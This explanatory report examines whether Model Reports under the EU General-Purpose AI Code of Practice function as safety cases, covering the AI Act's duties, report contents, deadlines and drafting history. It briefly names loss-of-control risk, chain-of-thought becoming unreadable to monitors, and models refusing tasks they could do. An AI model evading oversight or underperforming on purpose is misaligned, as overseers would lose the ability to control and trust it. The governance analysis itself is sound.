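# Whether the model reports under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice work as safety cases

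## Safety cases, the AI Act and the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook that developers of general-purpose AI models can follow to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). A company that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter and develops one of the most advanced models must write a Safety and Security Model Report before it releases the model. In the report, the company must justify why the model's systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm) are acceptable.

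Engineers in aviation, rail and defence have long written documents with a similar purpose, called safety cases. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough, and in several of those industries a regulator has to accept it before anyone may operate the system. The Code uses the word "report" instead, and no regulator has to accept a Model Report before release. Whether the reports still work as safety cases depends on what a safety case is and on what European law requires of the companies that write the reports.

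### What a safety case is

The UK Ministry of Defence has long required safety cases for the equipment it buys. Its guidance to project teams, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), uses the definition in Defence Standard 00-56, the ministry's standard on safety management. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety engineers usually divide it into a claim, the evidence, and the argument connecting the two.

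Suppose a builder claims that a mobile crane can lift loads of up to two tonnes on a particular site without breaking or toppling. The evidence might be a test lift of two and a half tonnes, the maker's strength calculations, the inspection log and a soil survey. None of these is enough on its own to show that the claim is true. The argument is that the calculations and the test lift rule out a broken boom, the inspection log rules out wear since the test, and the soil survey rules out the crane sinking on one side and tipping over. Someone who doubts the claim can then check each step. For example, if the test took place on concrete and the site is wet clay, the test lift is no evidence about toppling, so that part of the argument depends on the soil survey. If the builder supplied the same four documents without the argument, the reader would have to work this out alone.

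The ministry accepts many kinds of evidence, including test results, historical records, analysis and expert judgement. It expects the case to grow with the project, from the first concept to the equipment's entry into service, and to be as long as the system's complexity and risk warrant.

The ministry distinguishes the safety case, which is the whole body of argument and evidence, from the Safety Case Report, which summarises the case and also records how far the safety work has got. A project team uses the report to justify passing each major milestone. A document titled "Model Report" could therefore be a summary of a safety case or a summary with no safety case behind it.

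### Five tests

Five tests follow from the definition and from the ministry's guidance on how to use it.

1. Is there an explicit claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting?
2. Does an argument connect the evidence to the claim, so that a reader can see why the evidence is sufficient?
3. Is there a standard of acceptability that fixes how much risk is too much?
4. Does somebody independent of the author scrutinise the argument?
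5. Does a decision depend on the result, so that a weak case can stop or change the project?

The tests differ in authority because the definition explicitly includes the claim and the argument but only implies a standard of acceptability through the word "safe". The guidance specifies that standard by requiring project teams to show that every risk they have identified is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this British rule, a duty-holder must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

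There is weaker support for requiring independent scrutiny and a decision that depends on the safety case, because these come from the guidance and not from the definition. The ministry calls for independent, suitably qualified reviewers "where necessary". If a system needs permission from outside the project, its safety case has to contain the regulator's approval or rejection. Even then, the outcome can be conditional. A project may pass a milestone with gaps in its safety information, provided that the responsible official works out how to limit the use of the equipment in the meantime and how to enforce the limits.

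Under the definition alone, a document could therefore count as a safety case even if nobody but its author had checked it and nobody had the power to refuse it, which would not be enough for someone thinking of how defence or rail regulators use safety cases. Much of the room for disagreement about the Model Reports comes from this difference.

### Models with systemic risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for every provider of a general-purpose model and heavier duties for providers of models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* page carries the law as amended to 27 July 2026. Under that article, a model is in the heavier category if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those. The Commission can decide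 this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Its criteria include the number of users, how far the model can scale, and the tools it can access.

In practice, whether a model counts as having high-impact capabilities depends mostly on how much computation was used to train it. The law presumes that it has them once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. The Commission can move that threshold as the technology changes. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that between 5 and 15 companies worldwide have models above it.

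A provider can contest the presumption. Article 52 sets out the procedure, which is reproduced in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The notification may include arguments that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, and the Commission must reject those arguments if the provider has not substantiated them. This is the closest the Act's chapter on general-purpose models comes to having a regulator rule on a provider's argument about risk. But the ruling covers only whether the model belongs in the systemic-risk category, not how much risk is acceptable in a model that does.

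For models in the category, Article 55(1) adds four duties. Providers must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they arise from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, without undue delay;
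- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risk but does not set a level of risk at which they may stop. It also does not require them to argue in writing that a model has reached such a level, or to get approval before release. A provider could meet all four of the article's duties without writing a safety case. The requirement for a written justification comes from the Code.

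### The legal effect of the Code

The Act uses codes of practice to turn those broad duties into steps a company can follow. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the drafting of these codes. The Office may invite providers and national authorities to take part, and civil society, industry and academics may support the work. The Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, must aim for codes that cover at least the duties in Article 53, which apply to all general-purpose models, and those in Article 55. This coverage must include procedures for assessing and managing systemic risk, "including the documentation thereof". That phrase is the closest thing in the Act to a basis for the Model Report.

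The finished Code has twelve commitments in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Ten of the commitments are in the safety and security chapter, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that appropriate measures will often require at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

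The Commission must assess whether a code covers the duties in the Act and publish the result. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may write binding common rules instead. In this case, the Commission and the Board endorsed the Code, on 1 August 2025 according to *EU AI Act* (2025) by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The endorsement covers the text of the Code, not anything that a company later files under it.

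Under Article 55(2), a provider that complies with a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so authorities treat it as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The presumption applies only to the duties the standard covers. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and until one appears, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. Some commentators say that signing the Code also gives a company the presumption, but the wording of Article 55(2) does not support this. Providers who follow neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

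In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In recital 41, part of its explanatory preamble, they confirmed that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". They therefore also deleted the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" across the Union by approving it through an implementing act (a binding legal act of the Commission). Latham & Watkins had written in 2025 that the endorsement gave the Code general validity, but this was hard to reconcile with the Act even then, since general validity required that separate approval.

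The amendments removed the approval procedure, but Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved code of practice". Recital 41 fills the gap by allowing providers to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but it cites Article 54(2), which concerns providers' representatives in the EU. The legislators almost certainly meant Article 55(2).

The Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A signatory that follows every measure, including those on the Model Report, has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find that evidence insufficient.

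Signing the Code does simplify a company's relationship with the regulator. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promised signatories streamlined compliance and said enforcement would focus on whether they keep to the Code. According to Latham & Watkins, the AI Office can still fine signatories, but it will take their commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. The firm also expected the Office to look for comparable measures from companies that don't sign, but noted that holding them to the Code itself would defeat its voluntary character.

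### Dates and signatories

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code, ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission and the AI Board endorse the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply to newly released models |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
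| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply |

The Commission could not enforce the duties during their first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, and its staff said they would treat signatories who had not finished implementing the Code as acting in good faith. The Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), but did not change the wording of Article 55. Older models have the longest grace period. A model that reached the EU market in spring 2025 can lawfully lack a Model Report until August 2027. The August dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) and Latham & Watkins.

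The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, in its version of 9 September 2026, lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted about 26 names on the original list. The Commission allows companies with no systemic-risk model, and no plans for one, to sign the Safety and Security chapter, so most of the signatures need never lead to a Model Report.

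Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. When it announced the decision on 31 July 2025 (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), it objected to the Code's copyright provisions as overreach. The Commission expects xAI to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. The partial signature does not affect Model Reports, since the commitment to write them is in the chapter xAI signed.

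Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers of widely used models, are not on it either. If any of the three places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it must still meet the four duties in Article 55(1) and satisfy the Commission that its own methods do so, but it does not have to produce a Model Report.

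## What a model report must say and when it is due

A signatory writes its Model Report at the end of a risk assessment, and much of the report records that assessment. Measure 1.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the assessment as a loop of four steps. The signatory identifies the systemic risks its model could pose, analyses each of them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete the loop before placing the model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU, and again whenever the report needs an update. It may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still fits the model.

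### The assessment behind the report

In the first step, the provider works from five broad types of risk (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and picks out those that its model could pose at scale. Four specified risks go on the list whatever else it finds:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model could make attacks or accidents with such materials much easier to bring about or much worse in their effects.
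- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

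For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. It then gathers background information, tests the model, traces the path from the model's capabilities to the harm, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros, but a label such as "moderate" is also enough, so two providers can report the same risk in forms that can't be compared.

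In the third step, the provider applies the acceptance criteria from its own Framework, the document that sets its general rules for managing systemic risk, and leaves a safety margin for uncertainty. Under Measure 4.2, it may go on developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The duty to write a report is narrower because it depends on release in the EU. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months, or sell it only outside the EU, without having to give the AI Office a Model Report.

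### Describing the model

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text in full. Commitment 7 sets out the contents of the report in five measures. Under the first, Measure 7.1, the provider describes the model's design, training, capabilities and tendencies, and explains how it differs from the provider's other models. The provider also lists the versions on offer, with any differences in their risks and safeguards, and describes how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it. This description of use is the closest the report comes to the "stated use in a stated setting" in the definition of a safety case, but the provider does not have to limit its claim of safety to the uses it describes.

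Measure 7.1 also requires a specification of how the provider intends the model to behave. This covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse to help, and the system prompt, the set of instructions the model receives before a user's first message. The measure does not fix how detailed the specification must be. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a technical report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, takes the purpose of the specification to be helping the AI Office judge whether the safeguards are appropriate. It therefore proposes that a provider should have to include every detail that could significantly affect systemic risk. A rule against helping to make bombs, for example, would have to make clear whether the model may still give general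 information about bombs. The provider would also have to supply the system prompts of all its own products that use the model. This interpretation does not bind the AI Office, but without a rule like it, a provider could satisfy the measure with a page of general principles.

### Reasons for proceeding

The part of the report required by Measure 7.2 most resembles a safety case. Its first item is "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", including the safety margins. The provider must therefore make a claim about the model and give reasons for it. Measure 4.1 requires a decision on each risk on the provider's list and on the overall risk, so the justification must cover both.

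Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, has a rule in its Framework that a model is dangerous without special safeguards once it can complete 10 of 40 difficult hacking tasks. Because outsiders may later get more out of the model than Larkfield's own testers did, the company subtracts a margin of four tasks and applies the rule from six. The new model completes two. The justification would have to explain why the 40 tasks are a fair measure of what attackers need, why a margin of four is wide enough, and why a score of two therefore means that the risk is acceptable. If the model had completed eight tasks, Larkfield would instead have to argue that its safeguards will hold against people who try to get round them. The report would then depend on tests of the safeguards and much less on the hacking score.

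Measure 7.2 requires a "detailed" justification but does not specify its form, whereas the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case calls for a structured argument. A provider could set out each claim with its supporting evidence or write several pages of continuous prose. The amount of detail required depends partly on the Code's principle of proportionality, under which documentation should match the level of risk.

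The second item is a list of the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The crane builder from earlier would write that the claim fails if the ground becomes waterlogged or someone extends the boom. Larkfield might write that its claim fails if users connect the model to more powerful hacking tools, or if somebody publishes a reliable way round its filters. This requirement is valuable because the provider must commit in advance to what would show it to be wrong, and under Measure 7.6 it has grounds to update the report as soon as one of the conditions occurs. However, the provider chooses the conditions, and it can word them so loosely that nobody could tell whether they had occurred. For example, "a material change in the threat environment" would be much less useful than "a public method that gets past our filter in more than one attempt in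 twenty".

The third item is an account of how the provider decided to proceed. The provider must disclose whether anyone outside the company, such as a government, influenced the decision, and whether and how it used the findings of independent external evaluators. It does not have to name the person who decided or record objections from its own staff. Such objections would help a regulator judge how close the decision was.

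### The evidence

Measure 7.3, by far the longest of the five, covers the evidence. The provider reports how it identified the risks, how it assumed people would use the model, the results of its risk modelling, and its estimate of each risk. It includes all test results that bear on the risks and explains what the tasks were, how it scored them and, where possible, how people did on them. It also reports what access, staff and computing resources the testers had, which matters because a low score means little if they had only a few days or an inferior version of the model.

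The provider must also compare two estimates of each risk, one for the model with its safeguards in place and one for the model "fully elicited", meaning that testers have used better prompts, extra tools or further training to draw out everything it can do. Under Appendix 3.2, the testers must at least match the skill and effort of the people likely to misuse the model. The gap between the two estimates shows how much the provider's case depends on the safeguards. If both estimates are low, the safeguards could fail without much harm, but if the risk is low only with the safeguards in place, the case depends on the provider's evidence that they work.

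For each relevant test, the provider attaches at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can use these to spot problems that a score does not show, such as a model refusing tasks it could have done or a software fault cutting its answers short. Five samples are enough to reveal a fault that affects most of the answers, but they often miss rarer ones. If a fault spoils one run in ten, five random samples will miss it 59 per cent of the time, and it would take 29 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. The Office can ask for more samples afterwards, and the Code sets no conditions on such a request. The provider must also include any run that materially shaped its understanding of a risk.

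The rest of Measure 7.3 requires the provider to list every safety mitigation, explain why each one is robust enough, and describe its limits. The provider must also name the kinds of attacker it aims to keep out and explain how its security measures do this. It must outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and what new safeguards it plans. This gives the AI Office some warning of the next model, although the Code treats these plans as subject to change.

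### Outside reports and news from the frontier

Measure 7.4 requires the provider to include any available reports from the independent external evaluators who tested the model and from independent security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows, and to explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used no external evaluator, it must show that one of the Code's exceptions applied. Evaluators still decide whether to publish their findings, and including a report does not mean the provider endorses it.

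Under Measure 7.5, the provider tells the AI Office about developments that change the risks from AI more widely, such as a new way of making models more capable or a method that makes it easier to train them on computers in many places. Another example is a model whose chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, has become harder for people to read, which can weaken any safeguard that relies on reading it. The measure is meant to keep the regulator informed about the field and has little to do with the justification. A safety case for one piece of equipment would not normally contain anything like it.

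### Delivery to the AI Office

Measure 7.7 requires the provider to give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The provider may redact only what national security law requires. The Office must treat the contents as confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. There is no waiting period, so a provider can send the report and release the model on the same day.

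The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that, under the Act, that day comes when the model is first supplied for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. It can be supplied as a download or through a programming interface, which lets customers' software call the model on the provider's computers. A launch to a few European customers should therefore trigger the deadline just as a general release does.

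A provider can also submit most of the report up to 15 business days after release, if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report "without delay". The interim report contains the reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) and material changes to the systemic risk landscape (Measure 7.5). The model description, test results, samples and outside reports can come later. For up to three weeks, then, the public can use a model while the regulator has the provider's argument but not the evidence for it. The drafters evidently considered the justification the most urgent part of the report, but it is also the hardest part to check without the rest.

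The Code does not define good faith or provide a procedure for the Office to confirm it, and a provider planning a launch would want to know beforehand whether the Office will accept that it is acting in good faith. The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses the phrase for signatories that needed time to implement the Code after signing it, which does not help much in judging a company that has been following the Code for a year.

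### Updates

A provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. Besides the conditions it listed in advance, Measure 7.6 gives these examples:

- the model's capabilities or the way people use it have changed materially, or will;
- a serious incident or a near miss has occurred, involving this model or a similar one;
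- new developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, for instance because better test methods now exist.

The provider should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". But if the provider causes the problem by changing the model, it must repeat the full assessment and complete the updated report before it releases the change.

This rule can apply even to major launches, because the European Commission counts everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run, the initial training that gives a model its general abilities, as the same model. A much improved version built on the same run is therefore an update, not a new model, even if the company gives it a new name. The provider updates its existing report and sends it within five business days of "confirming" the update, which means obtaining the approvals that its internal rules require.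 If the approval comes on the day of the launch, the Office may receive the report a week after the public receives the upgrade. The 15-day extension also applies to updates, so the wait could be longer. For a new model, the Office would normally have the full report by the time of release, or at least an interim report without delay.

A provider must also send an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk on its list. Each updated report covers all five measures again and includes a log of what changed and why.

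Providers can only make these updates if they learn what happens after release. The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where companies that have signed the Code discuss how to apply it. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the Office discussed at the July 2026 meeting how information about real-world use could supplement the tests providers run before release. The Code gives examples of sources of this information, including user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, and records of attempts to break the model's rules of use.

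### Reduced duties

Appendix 2 requires less of a provider whose model is no riskier than one already treated as safe, which it calls a safe reference model. A safe reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must either have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, with the AI Office having received its Model Report. Second, the provider must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the provider's own models. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

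Both ways to meet the first condition are lenient. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reprints with the Code, the drafting chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the advanced models on the EU market when the Code appeared. All three would qualify by date, although no provider had to assess them under the Code. For later models, it is enough that the AI Office has received the report, even if nobody there has read it or agreed with it.

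The provider then has to show that the new model is similarly safe or safer. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference on quick tests of its general and risk-relevant abilities, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference between the two models that would increase the risk. The provider makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model can be similarly safe on biological weapons and still need the full assessment for cyber offence.

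A model that passes does not need independent external evaluators for that risk before release, or special access for them afterwards. If it passes for every risk, it does not need the six-month updates either. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of three Anthropic models trained at the same time. If Anthropic can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and puts similar safeguards on Sonnet and Haiku, most of the work goes into Opus. The final text saves less work than this suggests, because Sonnet and Haiku would still need a Model Report that includes the reasons they meet the conditions. One report can cover several models, though, if readers cannot understand the assessment of one without the others.

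The appendix does not settle whether a model that qualified by comparison can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, the small increases allowed each time could add up over several releases. If a reference later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do all the work it skipped, but the models that relied on it can stay on sale in the meantime.

Small and medium-sized enterprises, and slightly larger companies, may give less detail in their reports to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary. They must still cover the same subjects by the same deadlines. They can also ask the AI Office for help with external evaluations.

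### The public summary

The full report goes only to the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires a provider to publish a summary "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and the provider decides, at least initially, when one is necessary. The summary must describe the results of the assessment and the safeguards at a high level, but the provider may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The measure does not mention the justification or set a date for publication. If the model is similarly safe or safer, the provider need not publish anything.

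### One release through the calendar

In January 2027, Larkfield plans its first model large enough to count as having systemic risk. Before a provider starts the large pre-training run, the European Commission expects it to estimate how much computation it will use, so the first deadline comes long before there is a model to test. The dates below are the latest that the rules allow, except for those of events that Larkfield controls or that happen to it.

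| Date | Event | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Larkfield estimates that training will pass 10^25 operations | |
| 25 January | It notifies the Commission | Within two weeks of knowing |
| 22 February | It confirms its Framework | Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release |
| 1 March | The AI Office has the Framework | Within five business days of confirmation |
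| April and May | Larkfield carries out the full assessment | Before release |
| 1 June | It releases the model in the EU and sends an interim report | Reasons for proceeding sent without delay |
| 22 June | The AI Office has the full Model Report | Up to 15 business days after release |
| 8 September | Larkfield learns that criminals used the model in a serious cybersecurity breach | |
| 13 September | It sends a first incident report | Within five days of learning of the model's involvement |
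| 11 October | It sends an interim incident report | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved |
| 15 October | It completes and confirms the updated Model Report, and the incident is resolved | Within a reasonable time |
| 22 October | The AI Office has the updated report | Within five business days of confirmation |
| 14 December | Larkfield sends its final incident report | Within 60 days of resolving the incident |

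Larkfield has to settle its Framework, including its criteria for acceptable risk, more than a month before it starts the full assessment. That makes it harder to choose a threshold to suit the results. Larkfield can still change the Framework in the meantime, but it must record what changed and why, and the AI Office receives the new version. If Larkfield had notified the Commission late, the other limit would have applied, and the Framework would have been due by 18 May.

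In its June report, Larkfield wrote that its argument on cyber offence would fail if outsiders found a reliable way round its filter for hacking requests, and in September the criminals found one. The incident and the listed condition each give Larkfield grounds to update the report. Measure 4.2 also requires Larkfield to make the risk acceptable again before it carries on, so it restricts the model's hacking-related abilities while it builds and tests a better filter. As Measure 7.6 is worded, Larkfield does not have to wait for the updated report before it installs the new filter, because the incident, rather than the filter, triggered the update.

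The incident reports have fixed deadlines, but the updated justification is only due within a "reasonable" time. Larkfield takes more than five weeks, and the AI Office would have to decide whether that was too long. Without the breach, Larkfield's first six-month update would have been due in December. An update after an incident has the same contents as a regular one, so the six months should start again in October. The next report would then be due in April 2028 if the model is still among Larkfield's most capable and none of the exceptions applies.

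## How the drafts settled on reports

The experts who wrote the Code published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025. They already asked providers for a "Safety and Security Report" in the first draft, which never uses the words "safety case". Those words are also missing from the systemic-risk part of the second draft and from the commitments, measures and glossary of the final chapter. Reports were therefore in the Code from the start and did not replace an earlier requirement for safety cases. Over eight months, the drafters changed what the report had to contain, who would see it, and whether the AI Office would get it before the provider made its decision.

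### The first draft

In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reprints with the final chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that the Commission had appointed them nine months earlier. They therefore had only a few weeks to produce the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Much of the draft set out only principles. They attached open questions to many of the measures on systemic risk, but none to Measure 13, which dealt with the report. Under the documentation measure, they asked what a standardised template for documents such as the report could look like, to reduce compliance costs. They did not ask whether the report should contain an argument.

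Under Measure 13, a provider would write a report for every systemic-risk model it developed, including models it never sold. The report would be the basis of any decision to develop or deploy the model. The provider would also have to:

- keep an in-progress report during training and add evidence at regular milestones, for example each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold;
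- give enough scientific detail for an independent assessment of its methods;
- include the results of a review of the report's contents, by outsiders if the risks were severe;
- send the report to the AI Office before the decision it concerned;
- send the same report that it used for its own decision;
- publish the report, with redactions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details.

Several of these duties resemble defence practice, in which the safety case grows with the project and a safety case report justifies passing each milestone. The first draft would have given the AI Office a similar document at a similar point, but no power to refuse. Under Measure 14, providers were to state in their Frameworks when a decision would need outside input or authorisation, with the AI Office mentioned as one possible source, but a provider could state that no decision ever would.

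The draft was much weaker on the argument itself. It asked for the results of the risk assessment and safeguard tests, but not for an explanation of why those results showed that the model was safe enough. A provider could have filed the results alone and left the AI Office to draw the conclusion.

The only reasoning the draft mentioned was a cost-benefit analysis. If a model met the provider's own conditions for stopping, Measure 14 allowed the provider to continue after either improving its safeguards or presenting such an analysis. On paper, a company could have concluded that a model's risks were intolerable and released the model anyway because it expected large benefits. A safety case is meant to show that the system is safe enough, not that its benefits justify the danger.

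### The second draft

The drafters received 354 submissions on the first draft and published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) five weeks after the first. They added a box headed "Explanation of changes" after most of the commitments, so this draft has the clearest record of their reasons.

The drafters renamed the document the "Safety and Security Model Report" to emphasise that each report concerns one model, while keeping the link to the Safety and Security Framework. They also dropped the rule that the AI Office must receive the same report the company used internally. Some respondents had called this rule onerous and said it would damage internal decision-making. The drafters' example was that legal departments might insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it.

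Suppose Larkfield's managers had approved a release using an internal file in which one tester objected that the hacking tasks were too easy. Under the first draft, the AI Office would have seen that file, including the objection. Under the second, Larkfield could have written a separate report for the Office and left the objection out, so the Office would no longer have seen the basis for the real decision. But the first draft might have made the internal file less honest, because Larkfield's lawyers, knowing the regulator would read it, might have discouraged the tester from writing the objection down.

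The drafters dropped the rule that providers give the regulator their own decision document, and wrote that they would instead ask for the reasoning behind the decision. The new Measure 5.3 required "a clear chain of reasoning" from the evidence in the report to the safety claims used to justify deployment. It also required the provider to state the conditions under which its conclusions would no longer hold. This measure is the part of the Code that most resembles a safety case.

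Measure 5.3 comes closer to the ministry's definition than the first draft does, because it requires the argument as well as the evidence. It is arguably closer than the final text too, because the final Measure 7.2 calls for a "detailed justification" but does not specify that it must show how the evidence supports each claim. The drafters also reduced the role of benefits. They encouraged providers to consider them, but a provider that had decided not to proceed could reverse that decision only after adding safeguards and showing that the risk was below the provider's unacceptable level.

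The report's connection to the provider's decisions weakened as its argument became stronger. In the first draft, the report was the basis of those decisions, but in the second, its stated purpose was to show the AI Office how the provider had applied its Framework. The drafters also limited the reporting duty to models placed on the EU market and dropped the in-progress report during training, although providers continued to have to assess risks at milestones. Under Measure 6.3, however, a provider would still document its evidence in a Model Report before deploying a model, even internally. The drafters did not explain how this fitted with the narrower commitment.

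The deadline moved as well. Providers had worried that sending a report to the AI Office in advance might imply that they needed approval. In response, the drafters made the report due when a model is placed on the market, "not before", and only encouraged providers to send it two weeks earlier.

Providers had also feared that testing by outside experts could lead to a "de facto pre-approval regime". Other respondents wanted mandatory external testing before release. The drafters kept the requirement but limited it to certain cases, mainly those in which the provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the market. They pointed out that the results would go into a report due only at release, and that providers could disagree with the assessors as long as they said so in the report. The drafters stated that they used the report's late deadline to reassure companies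 that nobody was approving their models.

They also relaxed the rules on publication after providers complained that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. A provider could redact more commercial information or publish a system card instead. Many developers already published system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards.

### The third draft and the final chapter

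The second draft contained dozens of "key performance indicators", numerical targets for checking whether a provider had carried out a measure. Several concerned the evidence in the report. For the highest risk tier, at least 80 per cent of the evaluations had to be state of the art, and half of the evaluations had to have been reproduced. Providers had to report the uncertainty of every evaluation they relied on. The AI Office could have checked these targets easily, but they counted every evaluation equally. A provider with ten tests could have met the reproduction target by repeating the five easiest, even if its argument depended on one of the others.

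The drafters removed all the indicators from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and said not to expect them in the final version. Instead, they wrote, they had "sharpened" the commitments on reporting. They described their other changes mainly as streamlining, clarifying, adding detail and simplifying. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the draft has four documents: a list of commitments and separate texts on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The preamble and the first commitments on systemic risk do not contain the term "safety case".

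Dropping the percentage targets made the report more important, because the AI Office would depend more on the provider's own account of what it had done and why that was enough.

The number of commitments on systemic risk also fell, from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final chapter. The table compares the report in the first two drafts with the report in the final chapter.

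| | First draft | Second draft | Final chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Safety and Security Report | Safety and Security Model Report | Safety and Security Model Report |
| Use of "safety case" | None | None in the systemic-risk part | None in the commitments, measures or glossary |
| Models covered | All systemic-risk models the provider develops | Those it places on the EU market | Those it places on the EU market |
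| What the provider must justify | Going ahead, if it relies on a cost-benefit analysis | Its decision to deploy, with a chain of reasoning from evidence to claims | Why the systemic risks are acceptable |
| Conditions under which the reasons fail | Not required | Required | Required |
| Same document as the one used internally | Required | Not required | Not required |
| When the AI Office receives it | Before the decision | By release, and preferably two weeks earlier | By release, though most of it can follow up to 15 business days later in some cases |
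| Publication | The report, with redactions | The report or a similar document | A summary, if necessary |

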